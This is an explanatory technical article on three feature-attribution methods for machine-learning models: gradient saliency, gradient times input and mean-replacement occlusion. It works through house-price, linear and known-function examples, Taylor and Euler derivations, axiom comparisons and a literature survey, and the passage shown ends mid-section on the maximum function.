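# Gradient saliency, gradient times input and mean-replacement occlusion: how they work and when they mislead

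## What feature attribution tries to answer

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining one output of a trained machine-learning model. An attribution method gives each part of the input a score for how much it mattered to that output. The scores can be shown as a heatmap over the pixels of a photograph or as a number under each word of a sentence. Gradient saliency, gradient times input and mean-replacement occlusion are among the oldest and simplest of these methods. The first two start from the derivatives of the model's output with respect to its input. Mean-replacement occlusion replaces one part of the input with its average over the data, runs the model again and records how much the output changes.

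All three methods are easy to code. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that computing the gradient of an output with respect to the input words takes only one line in a framework such as TensorFlow. So people often try these methods first and use them as baselines for newer ones. Interpreting the scores is harder than computing them, partly because "how much it mattered" can mean at least three different things.

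### Models, features and gradients

A model here is a function f(x) that takes a list of numbers x and outputs a single number. Each input number is a feature, though it is often convenient to treat a group of numbers, such as an image patch or a word, as one feature.

Suppose a model estimates house prices, in thousands of dollars, from floor area in square metres, distance from the city centre in kilometres, and number of bathrooms. Suppose also that training has produced this formula:

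f(x) = 100 + 2 × area + 15 × max(0, 10 − distance) + 0 × bathrooms

For a house of 120 square metres, 12 kilometres out, with three bathrooms, the distance term is max(0, −2) = 0. The estimate is therefore 100 + 240 = 340, or $340,000.

The partial derivative of f with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. For floor area it is 2, so each extra square metre adds $2,000. For distance it depends on where the house is. At 6 kilometres the derivative is −15, so another kilometre lowers the output by $15,000. At 12 kilometres it is zero, because distance has no effect in this model beyond 10 kilometres. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives at one input, which is (2, 0, 0) for the house at 12 kilometres.

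The piece max(0, 10 − distance) is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network contains thousands or millions of these units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies the ReLU. The network's function is therefore made of flat facets, with creases where units switch on or off. The gradient gives the slopes of the facet containing the input. Software computes it by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. At each ReLU, the derivative passes through unchanged if the unit is on and becomes zero if it is off. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the features.

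A house-price model has one output, so the number to explain is clear. An image classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 raw scores, called logits, and a final step called softmax turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. One number has to be chosen as f(x), and it is usually the logit of one class. A class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits. If two classes have logits 2 and 0, the first has a probability of about 0.88. Lowering the second logit to −1 raises that probability to about 0.95, although the evidence for the first class has not changed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this as the reason for using logits to generate images typical of a class, and it also uses logits for its saliency maps. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for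 explaining language models, uses logits by default for the same reason.

A language model fits the same scheme. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and produces a logit for every token that could come next. The f(x) to explain might be the logit of the token it outputs, or the difference between that logit and another token's.

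### Three questions behind the word "importance"

Sensitivity is how much the output would change if a feature changed slightly, and the gradient measures it directly. For the house above, the price estimate is sensitive to floor area and not at all to distance. The two gradients have different units, dollars per square metre and dollars per kilometre, so ranking the features requires deciding what change in area is comparable to a given change in distance.

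A feature's contribution is how much of the output is due to the feature having its actual value rather than some other value. Measuring it requires a reference value that stands for the feature's absence. Suppose the average house in the data has 100 square metres, sits 6 kilometres out and has two bathrooms. Replacing the real distance with the average raises the estimate from 340 to 400, so being 12 kilometres out contributes −60. This is the largest contribution of the three features in magnitude, even though sensitivity to distance was zero, and both numbers are correct.

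The contribution also depends on the reference value. Floor area contributes +40 relative to the average house and +240 relative to zero, but the second figure compares the house with one that has no floor. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the reference values in common use: all zeros, the population mean, a random training example, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of an image. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and that a heatmap means little unless its maker reports them.

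The feature's relation to the real-world target, here the price houses sell for, is a separate question. In the sales records, houses with more bathrooms presumably sell for more, since they tend to be larger. The model ignores bathrooms because floor area already carries that information. Sensitivity and contribution are therefore both exactly zero, but an analyst who concluded that bathrooms are unrelated to prices would be wrong. It can also be wrong to conclude that a feature is related to prices because the model uses it. A model may rely on the street number because of an accident of its training data, or on a feature that is useful only because it cancels noise in another one (a suppressor variable).

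| Feature | Sensitivity | Contribution, against the average house | Relation to real sale prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area, 120 m² | +2 per m² | +40 | Larger houses sell for more |
| Distance, 12 km | 0 | −60 | Distant houses sell for less |
| Bathrooms, 3 | 0 | 0 | Houses with more bathrooms sell for more |

Gradient saliency measures sensitivity, while mean-replacement occlusion measures contribution relative to the feature's average. Gradient times input tries to estimate contribution from the gradient alone, by assuming that the local slope holds down to zero. None of the three measures a relationship in the real world or the effect of changing something there. Whether adding a bathroom would raise the sale price, for example, is a causal question, and Sarpong and Commey call confusing attribution with causal effect a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields.

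The literature distinguishes sensitivity from contribution, but its terms are confusing. Following Ancona and colleagues, Bastings and Filippova use "sensitivity" for what the plain gradient measures and "saliency" for each word's marginal effect on the prediction, which they say gradient times input captures. By these definitions, the method that nearly everyone calls gradient saliency measures sensitivity instead. Everyday descriptions are less precise. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, the attribution unit of a university course on language models, gives the core question as "Which parts of the input were most important for the model's output?" This wording makes clear that the question is about the model's output rather than real prices, but it doesn't distinguish sensitivity from contribution.

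### Where the methods came from

The idea of removing a feature to see what changes predates the neural-network papers usually cited for it. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko compared a model's prediction for a single case with and without a given feature. Doing this strictly meant retraining the model without each feature in turn, so to save time they proposed replacing the feature's value with a neutral one.

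In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) instead defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at that input. They tried this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. They trained it on counts of 142 molecular fragments in 2,000 compounds, then computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds. When they ordered the fragments by average gradient, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to be harmful ranked near the top. The five known to be protective had an average rank of 138 out of 142. The gradients also showed that fragments called epoxides raised the predicted risk in most molecules but not in steroids. This exception matches established chemistry, and a single global ranking would not have shown it.

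The gradient reflects chemistry here only because the model had already learned some chemistry. Baehrens and colleagues state that their explanations concern the label the algorithm gives, whether or not that label is right, so they faithfully explain a bad model's bad predictions.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced occlusion to image recognition in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, to test whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the background. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. With a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball stayed visible, the top prediction became "tennis ball". With a car, the classifier depended most on the wheel. The grey square is not exactly the average of the data,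 but it serves the same purpose, as a neutral replacement for the covered pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the gradient to large image networks a month later. They reasoned that in a linear model, the size of each weight is a natural measure of a pixel's importance. Near any given image, a deep network can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. They described the result as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most, and added that one can expect such pixels to lie on the object. This expectation goes beyond sensitivity to something closer to contribution, and they supported it with a test. They entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge using saliency maps from a network trained without object locations, and got 46.4% error, against 29.9% for a winner that did train on locations. The maps therefore contained information about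 position, though the procedure also used colour to spread each map over the rest of the object.

Gradient times input has two separate origins. One is *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014). A word can't be varied continuously, so the paper represents each word's presence by a variable set to 1 and takes the derivative with respect to that variable. This derivative is the gradient at the word's embedding multiplied entry by entry by the embedding, then summed. The paper applies the same calculation to whole sentences in film reviews and ranks them by the size of the result. When only the top fifth of each review was kept, a separate classifier judged the review's sentiment correctly 82.84% of the time, compared with 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences.

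In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) observed that multiplying the gradient by the input makes image saliency maps look much better. They justified the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. They used it as a baseline for their own method, DeepLIFT, rather than recommending it, and it has mostly been used as a baseline since. DeepLIFT measures how far each unit in the network departs from its value under a chosen reference input.

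### Current uses

All three methods now see regular use on language models, both on the input tokens and on the numbers inside the network.

The library by Poché and colleagues offers ten attribution methods for input tokens, including gradient saliency and occlusion. By default it multiplies the gradient by the input for every gradient-based method, so a user who selects "saliency" without changing the settings gets gradient times input. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes an interface that shows saliency and occlusion scores as interactive heatmaps, then uses a second model to explain each heatmap in writing. This makes it harder for readers of the explanation to tell which question the scores were meant to answer. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses gradient times input as a baseline, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*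 (2026) uses both gradient times input and occlusion.

Inside the network, the features are activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. They can belong to single neurons or to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The gradient is useful here because one backward pass scores every component, while testing them one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, use gradient times input as a baseline on four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Their version multiplies the gradient by the difference between an activation on the original text and the same activation on an altered text, which supplies the reference value. Their method, which learns the ranking of components by training, did significantly better than every baseline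 they tested.

Mean replacement is also commonly applied to activations, where it is called "mean ablation". Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used it at OpenAI to isolate the part of a small model responsible for a given task. They froze everything else at its average over the training data and checked that the model could still do the task. The part that closes a quotation with the right kind of quote mark has only 12 nodes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) evaluates its circuits in the same way. These experiments replace many activations at once, so they test a set of components as a whole and do not score each one. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) mean-ablates only chosen attention heads and measures how much the model's prediction error rises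 over 10,000 web documents.

The choice of reference matters as much for activations as it did for the house. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several replacements in one 32-billion-parameter model. Replacing the activations of neurons identified as serving language tasks with their values on a contrasting input lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 percentage points, while replacing them with mean values lowered it by 6.2 points. The contrasting input pushes the model towards a wrong answer, whereas the mean mostly removes information.

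## How the three scores are computed

All three methods start from a trained model, an input x and one output number f(x) to explain. Here x_i is the value of feature i in this input, and μ_i is that feature's average over the data.

Gradient saliency takes two passes through the model:

1. Run the model forwards on x to get f(x).
2. Backpropagate from f(x) to the input, which gives ∂f/∂x_i for every feature at once.
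3. Report these derivatives, often as absolute values.

Gradient times input uses the same two passes, then multiplies each derivative by x_i. Mean-replacement occlusion needs no derivatives:

1. Compute each μ_i once from the data.
2. Run the model on x to get f(x).
3. For each feature in turn, copy x, set feature i to μ_i, run the model on the copy and subtract the result from f(x).

| Method | Score of feature i | Units | Cost for n features |
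|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | ∂f/∂x_i, or its absolute value | Output per unit of the feature | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Gradient times input | x_i × ∂f/∂x_i | Output | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Mean-replacement occlusion | f(x) − f(x with x_i = μ_i) | Output | n + 1 forward passes |

If the house-price model took floor area in square feet instead of square metres, the gradient for area would be about one eleventh as large, but the gradient times input and occlusion scores would stay the same.

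Occlusion takes much more computation than the gradient methods on images. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so scoring each one by occlusion takes 50,177 runs of the model. Dividing the picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels reduces this to 197. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017) report in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that such methods can take hours for a single image. However, occlusion needs only the model's inputs and outputs, whereas the gradient methods need a differentiable model and access to its internals.

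Many papers, including the one by Ancona and colleagues, define occlusion with zero as the reference value. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) allows any reference value for each feature, including the mean. Zero replacement and mean replacement are identical if the data are centred, meaning that each feature's mean was subtracted before training, because the mean is then zero.

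### A linear example

Take f(a, b) = 3a − 2b + 5 at a = 4 and b = 1, where the output is 15. Suppose a averages 2 over the data and b averages 1.

The gradient is (3, −2). Multiplying it by the input gives (12, −2). Mean replacement sets a to 2, which lowers the output to 9, so a scores 6. Replacing b changes nothing because b already equals its mean of 1, so b scores 0.

| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
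| Gradient | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| Mean replacement | 6 | 0 | 6 |

All of these numbers are correct. The gradient gives the effect of raising a feature by one. Gradient times input gives the effect of a being 4 rather than 0, and its scores sum to 10 because the output is 15 for this input and 5 when both features are zero. Mean replacement compares this input with an average one, for which the output is 9, so its scores sum to 6. The zero for b means that b is average on this input, not that the model ignores b.

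Gradient and gradient times input can also rank inputs differently. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, with $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second. The gradient is larger for the second investment, which is the right answer for someone deciding where to put the next dollar. Gradient times input is larger for the first, because it returns the amount each investment contributes to the final capital, $105,000 and $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores local and contribution scores global, and argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want the global kind.

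### Choices that change the scores

The name of a method leaves several settings open, and papers don't always report them.

The sign of the gradient can be kept, or removed by taking absolute values or squares. In the linear example, absolute values give (3, 2) and squares give (9, 4), which keeps the order but exaggerates the gap. Either way, the reader can no longer tell that increasing b lowers the output, and Ancona and colleagues left absolute-value saliency out of their comparison for this reason. Keeping the sign can hide a feature's effect when gradients are averaged over many inputs. If a feature has slope 3 on half of them and −3 on the other half, the average signed gradient is 0 and the average absolute gradient is 3. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the results of gradient-based methods on image classifiers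 consistently depended on taking absolute values, and used them in its later experiments.

Classifiers also require a choice between logits, probabilities and the loss. Let z_k be the logit of class k and p_k its probability. Differentiating the softmax gives

∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c × (∂z_c/∂x_i − Σ_k p_k ∂z_k/∂x_i)

The bracket is the gradient of the chosen class's logit minus a weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. So explaining a probability subtracts whatever also supports the other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a result of this form for Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer of an image network. In one of its examples, a picture of a cat and a boxer dog, the heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit also highlights the dog, but the heatmap for the probability does not.

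The usual training loss is −log p_c, and its gradient is the same bracket with the sign reversed and without the factor p_c. At a single input, ranking features by the size of the gradient therefore gives the same order for the probability and the loss. This helps explain why *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports little difference, with few exceptions, between using log-probabilities and probabilities.

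That paper argues for probabilities, on the grounds that training compares the probabilities with the right answers and treats logits as an intermediate step. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates a problem with using logits. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity depends on the input, it changes the gradient of every logit. The paper describes a network altered so that all its logits depended strongly on one corner of the image. Heatmaps from logits became badly distorted, while the network's predictions and the heatmaps from probabilities stayed the same. The alteration was deliberate, but ordinary training doesn't determine the shared quantity either, since the usual loss depends only on the probabilities.

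Simonyan and colleagues chose logits because a class's probability can rise merely through a rival class losing support. In the backdoor benchmark, explaining logits also located the relevant region better. The choice between logits and probabilities depends on whether evidence against the dog should count as evidence for the cat. If it should, the difference between the two logits is a good compromise, because a quantity shared by both cancels out and the score doesn't shrink as the model becomes confident. With two classes, the probability's gradient is the gradient of this difference multiplied by p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at even odds to about 0.01 at 99% confidence.

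For text, each token has an embedding e and a gradient g with one entry per embedding dimension, and these must be reduced to a single score. Gradient saliency usually takes the length (norm) of g, which is never negative. Gradient times input takes the dot product of e and g, which can have either sign. Suppose e = (1, −2) and g = (2, 1). The norm of g is about 2.2, but the dot product is 2 − 2 = 0. Changing the embedding in some directions would affect the output, but shrinking it slightly towards zero would not. A third option is the norm of the entry-by-entry product (2, −2), which is about 2.8 and, like the norm of g, is never negative.

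Occlusion requires choosing a patch size. In a linear model, a patch's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, so patch size affects only the map's resolution. In a nonlinear model, it can also change which regions score highly. For example, if either of two neighbouring pixels is enough to produce the output, removing one has no effect, and only a patch covering both gets a nonzero score. When Ancona and colleagues occluded a photograph with grey squares of several sizes, the map focused on the main subject only with the larger squares.

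The mean can be taken for each feature separately or over all features together. In white-on-black images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in nearly every image, so replacing them with their own means changes almost nothing. The mean over all pixels is dark grey, so using it puts a mark in the empty corner, which may then receive a nonzero score. For tabular data, only separate means make sense, because an average of square metres and kilometres is meaningless.

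### How occlusion and the gradient are related

Hold every feature except one fixed, and write g(t) for the output when that feature equals t. Let d = x_i − μ_i be the feature's distance from its mean. If g is smooth, a Taylor expansion around the actual value gives

g(μ_i) = g(x_i) − d × g′(x_i) + ½ d² × g″(x_i) − …

Subtracting this from g(x_i) gives the mean-replacement score:

occlusion = d × g′(x_i) − ½ d² × g″(x_i) + …

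The first term is the gradient times the feature's distance from its mean, d. The second term corrects for the change in slope between the mean and the actual value. For f = a² at a = 4 with a mean of 2, the slope is 8, the second derivative is 2 and d is 2. The formula gives 16 − 4 = 12, which matches 4² − 2² exactly. Gradient times input gives 4 × 8 = 32, because it multiplies the slope by the distance from zero and doesn't correct for the change in slope.

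Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*, prove the corresponding result with zero as the reference. Gradient times input is the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, and occlusion adds all the higher-order terms that involve the feature alone. Neither has a separate term for interactions between features, but the other features affect both scores because they are present when the model runs.

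Gradient times input equals mean replacement when two conditions hold. The feature's mean must be zero, or the gradient must be multiplied by d instead of x_i. The output must also change along a straight line as the feature moves from its mean to its actual value. A nonlinear function can meet this second condition. The product a × b, for example, is a straight line in a when b is fixed, so d times the gradient equals the occlusion score exactly.

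When the line is only nearly straight, the error is at most ½ d² times the largest second derivative along it. Features far from their mean are therefore most likely to cause disagreement. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to models whose features are human-readable concepts. For these models, occlusion and gradient times input are equal when the output is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant. Otherwise, the paper bounds the error using a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

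ReLU networks need more care. Their second derivative is zero everywhere except at the creases, where it doesn't exist, so the formula seems to promise perfect agreement. It fails whenever there is a crease between the mean and the actual value. A version that still works, which Ancona and colleagues give for a zero reference, replaces the Taylor series with an average:

occlusion = d × (average slope between μ_i and x_i)

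For the house at 12 kilometres, the slope is −15 between the mean of 6 kilometres and 10 kilometres, and 0 from 10 to 12, so the average slope is −10. Multiplying this average by d = 6 gives the −60 found earlier, whereas multiplying the slope at 12 kilometres by d gives 0.

How much this matters depends on the network. On one small digit classifier with smooth activation functions, Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input tracked occlusion more closely than the other gradient-based methods, which suggests the slope at the input was close to the average slope. All the methods they tested gave similar results on a shallow network for judging film reviews, which behaved almost linearly, with each word contributing regardless of its context. On Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of a change in output.

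They also proved that in networks whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, gradient times input equals a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn. If the network also has no added constants, both equal DeepLIFT with a reference of zero. Agreement between these methods on such a network therefore doesn't independently confirm that the scores are right. They also require the scores for any set of features to sum to the change in output when all of those features are set to zero together. Gradient times input and zero-reference occlusion meet this requirement for every set only when the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature can't capture how features interact.

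### Linear fits over different neighbourhoods

The three methods can also be seen as ways of fitting a linear model to f. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) describes eight attribution methods this way. Each method finds the linear function that best matches f on altered copies of the input, and uses that function's weights as the scores. The methods differ in how they alter the input and measure the match.

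For gradient saliency, the copies differ from x by a little random noise on every feature, and the fit matches the model's slopes. As the noise shrinks to zero, the result approaches the plain gradient. For gradient times input, the copies are x multiplied by a number just below 1, so all the features shrink towards zero together. For occlusion, each copy has one feature removed, and the fit matches the model's outputs. Han and colleagues remove a feature by setting it to zero, whereas mean replacement sets it to its average.

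They then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well a linear explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the gap between f and the best linear function overall. That gap is zero only if f is linear. So nobody can say which explanation is best without first specifying which changes to the input matter.

Han and colleagues tested the methods on a network with three hidden layers that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country, using World Health Organization data. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction moved, with less movement counting as better. Occlusion and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, while the gradient did best when they added random noise. A benchmark that removes features therefore favours methods that also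 remove features.

Han and colleagues argue that a good explanation of a linear model should return its weights. The gradient does this, while gradient times input and zero-reference occlusion return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They therefore prefer the gradient for continuous features and occlusion for binary features. Ancona and colleagues express the opposite preference. Neither preference can be proved correct, because someone may reasonably want either the weights or the contributions, as the investment example shows.

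### Which axioms the methods satisfy

Another way to compare methods is to list properties that any attribution should have and check them against the formulas. The standard list comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who used it to justify their own method, integrated gradients. Its main items are:

- Sensitivity (a): if the input differs from the reference in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
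- Sensitivity (b): if the function doesn't depend on a feature at all, that feature gets zero.
- Completeness: the scores sum to the output minus the output at the reference.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, even if their weights differ.

Completeness implies sensitivity (a). If only one feature differs from its reference value and the others score zero, that feature's score must equal the whole change in the model's output. The paper also requires linearity and symmetry. Linearity means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their scores. Symmetry means that interchangeable features with equal values and equal references get equal scores.

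The entries below follow from the formulas, with zero as the reference for the gradient methods and the vector of feature means for occlusion.

| Property | Gradient saliency | Gradient times input | Mean-replacement occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | No | No | Yes |
| Sensitivity (b) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for single features |
| Completeness | No | Only for some functions | Only for some functions |
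| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity | Only with signs kept | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both gradient methods fail sensitivity (a) because the output can change between the baseline and the input but be flat at the input itself. Occlusion passes because it measures the change directly. All three methods are invariant to implementation because they depend only on the function, with a small exception for gradients at points where a component such as ReLU has no derivative and software fills in a conventional value. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, which has slope 1, but common software returns 0 for its gradient at x = 0.

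Sarpong and Commey include a larger table of this kind in their survey, but several of its entries don't match the formulas. Gradient times input is complete for any ReLU network without added constants, not only for linear models as they state. Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, so the output changes linearly as the input scales from zero to x, and the products of gradient and input at x sum to the output. They leave completeness blank for occlusion, although it holds whenever the function is a sum of separate functions of each feature, because each replacement then changes only one term.

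The survey marks occlusion as conditionally satisfying sensitivity (b). This is right for patches, where an unused pixel can share the score of a used neighbour, but occlusion of single features always satisfies it. The survey also lists saliency as satisfying linearity, which fails once one takes absolute values. For example, the models x and −x each get a score of 1, but their sum, which is always zero, gets 0. Symmetry is left blank for both gradient methods, although both satisfy it. One section gives raw saliency as an example of a method that satisfies sensitivity (a), while another correctly states that it does not.

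*Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) marks both gradient methods as satisfying "sensitivity", but its definition combines both parts of the sensitivity axiom with completeness, and the methods satisfy only part (b) in general.

A method isn't necessarily better because it satisfies more axioms. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that, for a smooth model, any method satisfying completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity equals the gradient times the input's distance from the reference, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, the remainder is at most a constant times the number of features times the largest second derivative. They conclude that these axioms are too restrictive because they push different methods towards similar scores. The result is strongest for nearly linear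 models, where a newer method that satisfies the axioms can add little to the gradient times that distance. For a strongly curved model with thousands of features, the bound is so loose that two methods could satisfy all three axioms and still disagree widely.

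## What the scores look like for functions with known answers

When a heatmap looks wrong, the fault may lie with the model or with the attribution method, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell which. Functions with exact formulas avoid this problem. The average of three numbers, for example, requires no training, and anyone can check by hand how it depends on each number. If the scores for such a function mislead, the cause is the method or how people read its scores.

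The table shows the three methods' scores for twelve cases. The second column lists the means that occlusion substitutes for the features. Gradient times input has no such setting and always compares the input with zero.

| Function and input | Means | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of (2, 4, 9) | 4, 4, 4 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67, 1.33, 3 | −0.67, 0, 1.67 |
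| a × b at (3, 4) | 1, 1 | 12 | 4, 3 | 12, 12 | 8, 9 |
| a / b at (6, 3) | 3, 2 | 2 | 0.33, −0.67 | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Maximum of (5, 4.9, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0 | 0.1, 0, 0 |
| Maximum of (5, 5, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 5 | Undefined | Undefined | 0, 0, 0 |
| Minimum of (1, 3) | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Variance of (1, 2, 6) | 3, 3, 3 | 4.67 | −1.33, −0.67, 2 | −1.33, −1.33, 12 | 1.78, 0.44, 4 |
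| Variance of (11, 12, 16) | 13, 13, 13 | 4.67 | −1.33, −0.67, 2 | −14.67, −8, 32 | 1.78, 0.44, 4 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 10) at 10.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| min(1, a + b) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| a + b − 2ab at (1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

### Averages and products

The gradient of an average of n numbers is 1/n for every feature, whatever the numbers are. The function uses every number equally, but with 1,000 numbers each score is only 0.001, and someone who sees such small scores could easily conclude that the function ignores its input. The gradient of a sum is 1 for every feature, which looks like a much stronger result. But plotting code often rescales each heatmap to its own maximum, which makes the maps for the sum and the average identical.

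The gradient of an average is the same for every number, so it also doesn't show which numbers made a particular average high. For (2, 4, 9), gradient times input divides the output of 5 into 0.67, 1.33 and 3. Occlusion gives −0.67, 0 and 1.67, which sum to 1 because the output is 1 higher than it would be if every number equalled its mean of 4.

The second number equals its mean, so its occlusion score is zero for every function, like b's in the linear example. Gradient times input similarly gives a score of zero to any input whose value is zero, whatever the slope.

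For the product a × b with a = 3 and b = 4, the three methods rank the features differently. The gradient is larger for a, because raising a by one adds 4 to the output, while raising b by one adds 3. Gradient times input gives both features 12. Occlusion gives b the higher score, and b is further from its mean.

The scores for the product also can't be shares of the output, since 12 and 12 add up to 24 and the output is only 12. The excess comes from counting the features' joint effect twice. With both features at their means of 1, the output is 1. Raising only a to 3 adds 2, and raising only b to 4 adds 3. Raising both adds 11, so 6 of the increase appears only when both features rise. Occlusion includes this 6 in both scores, which gives 2 + 6 = 8 for a and 3 + 6 = 9 for b. Gradient times input also double-counts, but it starts from zero, where raising one feature alone doesn't change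 the output. The whole 12 therefore comes from the combination, and both scores include all of it.

### When gradient times input adds up to the output

A rule due to Euler predicts the total of the gradient times input scores for a large family of functions. Suppose that multiplying every feature by t multiplies the output by t^k:

f(t × x) = t^k × f(x) for every t > 0

A function is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all its inputs by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^k. Doubling all the inputs doubles their average, so the average has degree 1. Doubling two numbers quadruples their product, which has degree 2, and leaves their ratio unchanged, so the ratio has degree 0.

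Now differentiate both sides of the equation with respect to t. On the left, each feature t × x_i changes at the rate x_i, so the chain rule gives the sum of x_i times the partial derivatives at t × x. On the right, the derivative is k × t^(k−1) × f(x). Setting t = 1 gives

Σ x_i × ∂f/∂x_i = k × f(x)

The left side is the sum of the gradient times input scores. This sum equals the output for the average, twice the output for the product, and zero for the ratio. At (6, 3), the ratio is 2 and its scores are 2 and −2. A reader who expects scores to add up to the output could take the zero total to mean that the features cancel out and explain nothing.

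Banks often use the same arithmetic to divide a portfolio's risk among its parts. They multiply each part's size by the derivative of the total risk with respect to that size. *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios* (2007) calls the results Euler contributions. They add up to the total risk when the risk measure has degree 1, as the standard deviation does. The variance has degree 2, so its contributions add up to twice the total.

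*Sobolev Independence Criterion* (2019) applies Euler's rule to ReLU networks without biases (added constants). These networks have degree 1, but most networks do have biases. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) extends the result to networks with biases by treating each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The feature scores and bias scores then sum to the output. So if a ReLU network's gradient times input scores don't sum to the output, the biases account for the difference.

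Degree 0 matters for language models because most of them are transformers, which contain a step called LayerNorm. This step subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides the result by the standard deviation, so multiplying the whole list by a positive constant leaves the output almost unchanged. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that this step multiplies the total of the gradient times input scores by ε / (ε + variance), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about 99.999% of the total disappears. The individual scores can still be large, as they are for the ratio, but the positive and negative ones nearly cancel.

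For functions that aren't homogeneous, the gradient times input scores may not add up to a fixed multiple of the output. For e^x, the score of x is x × e^x, which is three times the output at x = 3 and minus the output at x = −1.

### Maximum and variance

For the maximum of (5, 4.9, 0), gradient times input attributes the entire output to the 5. The 4.9 scores zero, the same as the 0, even though it would become the maximum if the 5 fell below 4.9.

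Occlusion instead makes the largest input look unimportant. Replacing the 5 with its mean of 0 leaves 4.9 as the maximum, so the 5 scores only 0.1. If the second number were 0, the 5 would score 5. Occlusion here measures the gap between the largest input and the next largest. When the largest inputs tie at 5, that gap is zero, so every feature scores zero even though the output is 5. The gradient doesn't exist at a tie, so software either assigns the whole slope to one of the tied features or divides it between them.

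Occlusion gives a stranger result when the input is unusually low. If each feature averages 6, replacing any of the three numbers raises the maximum from 5 to 6, so every feature scores −1, including the one that determined the output.

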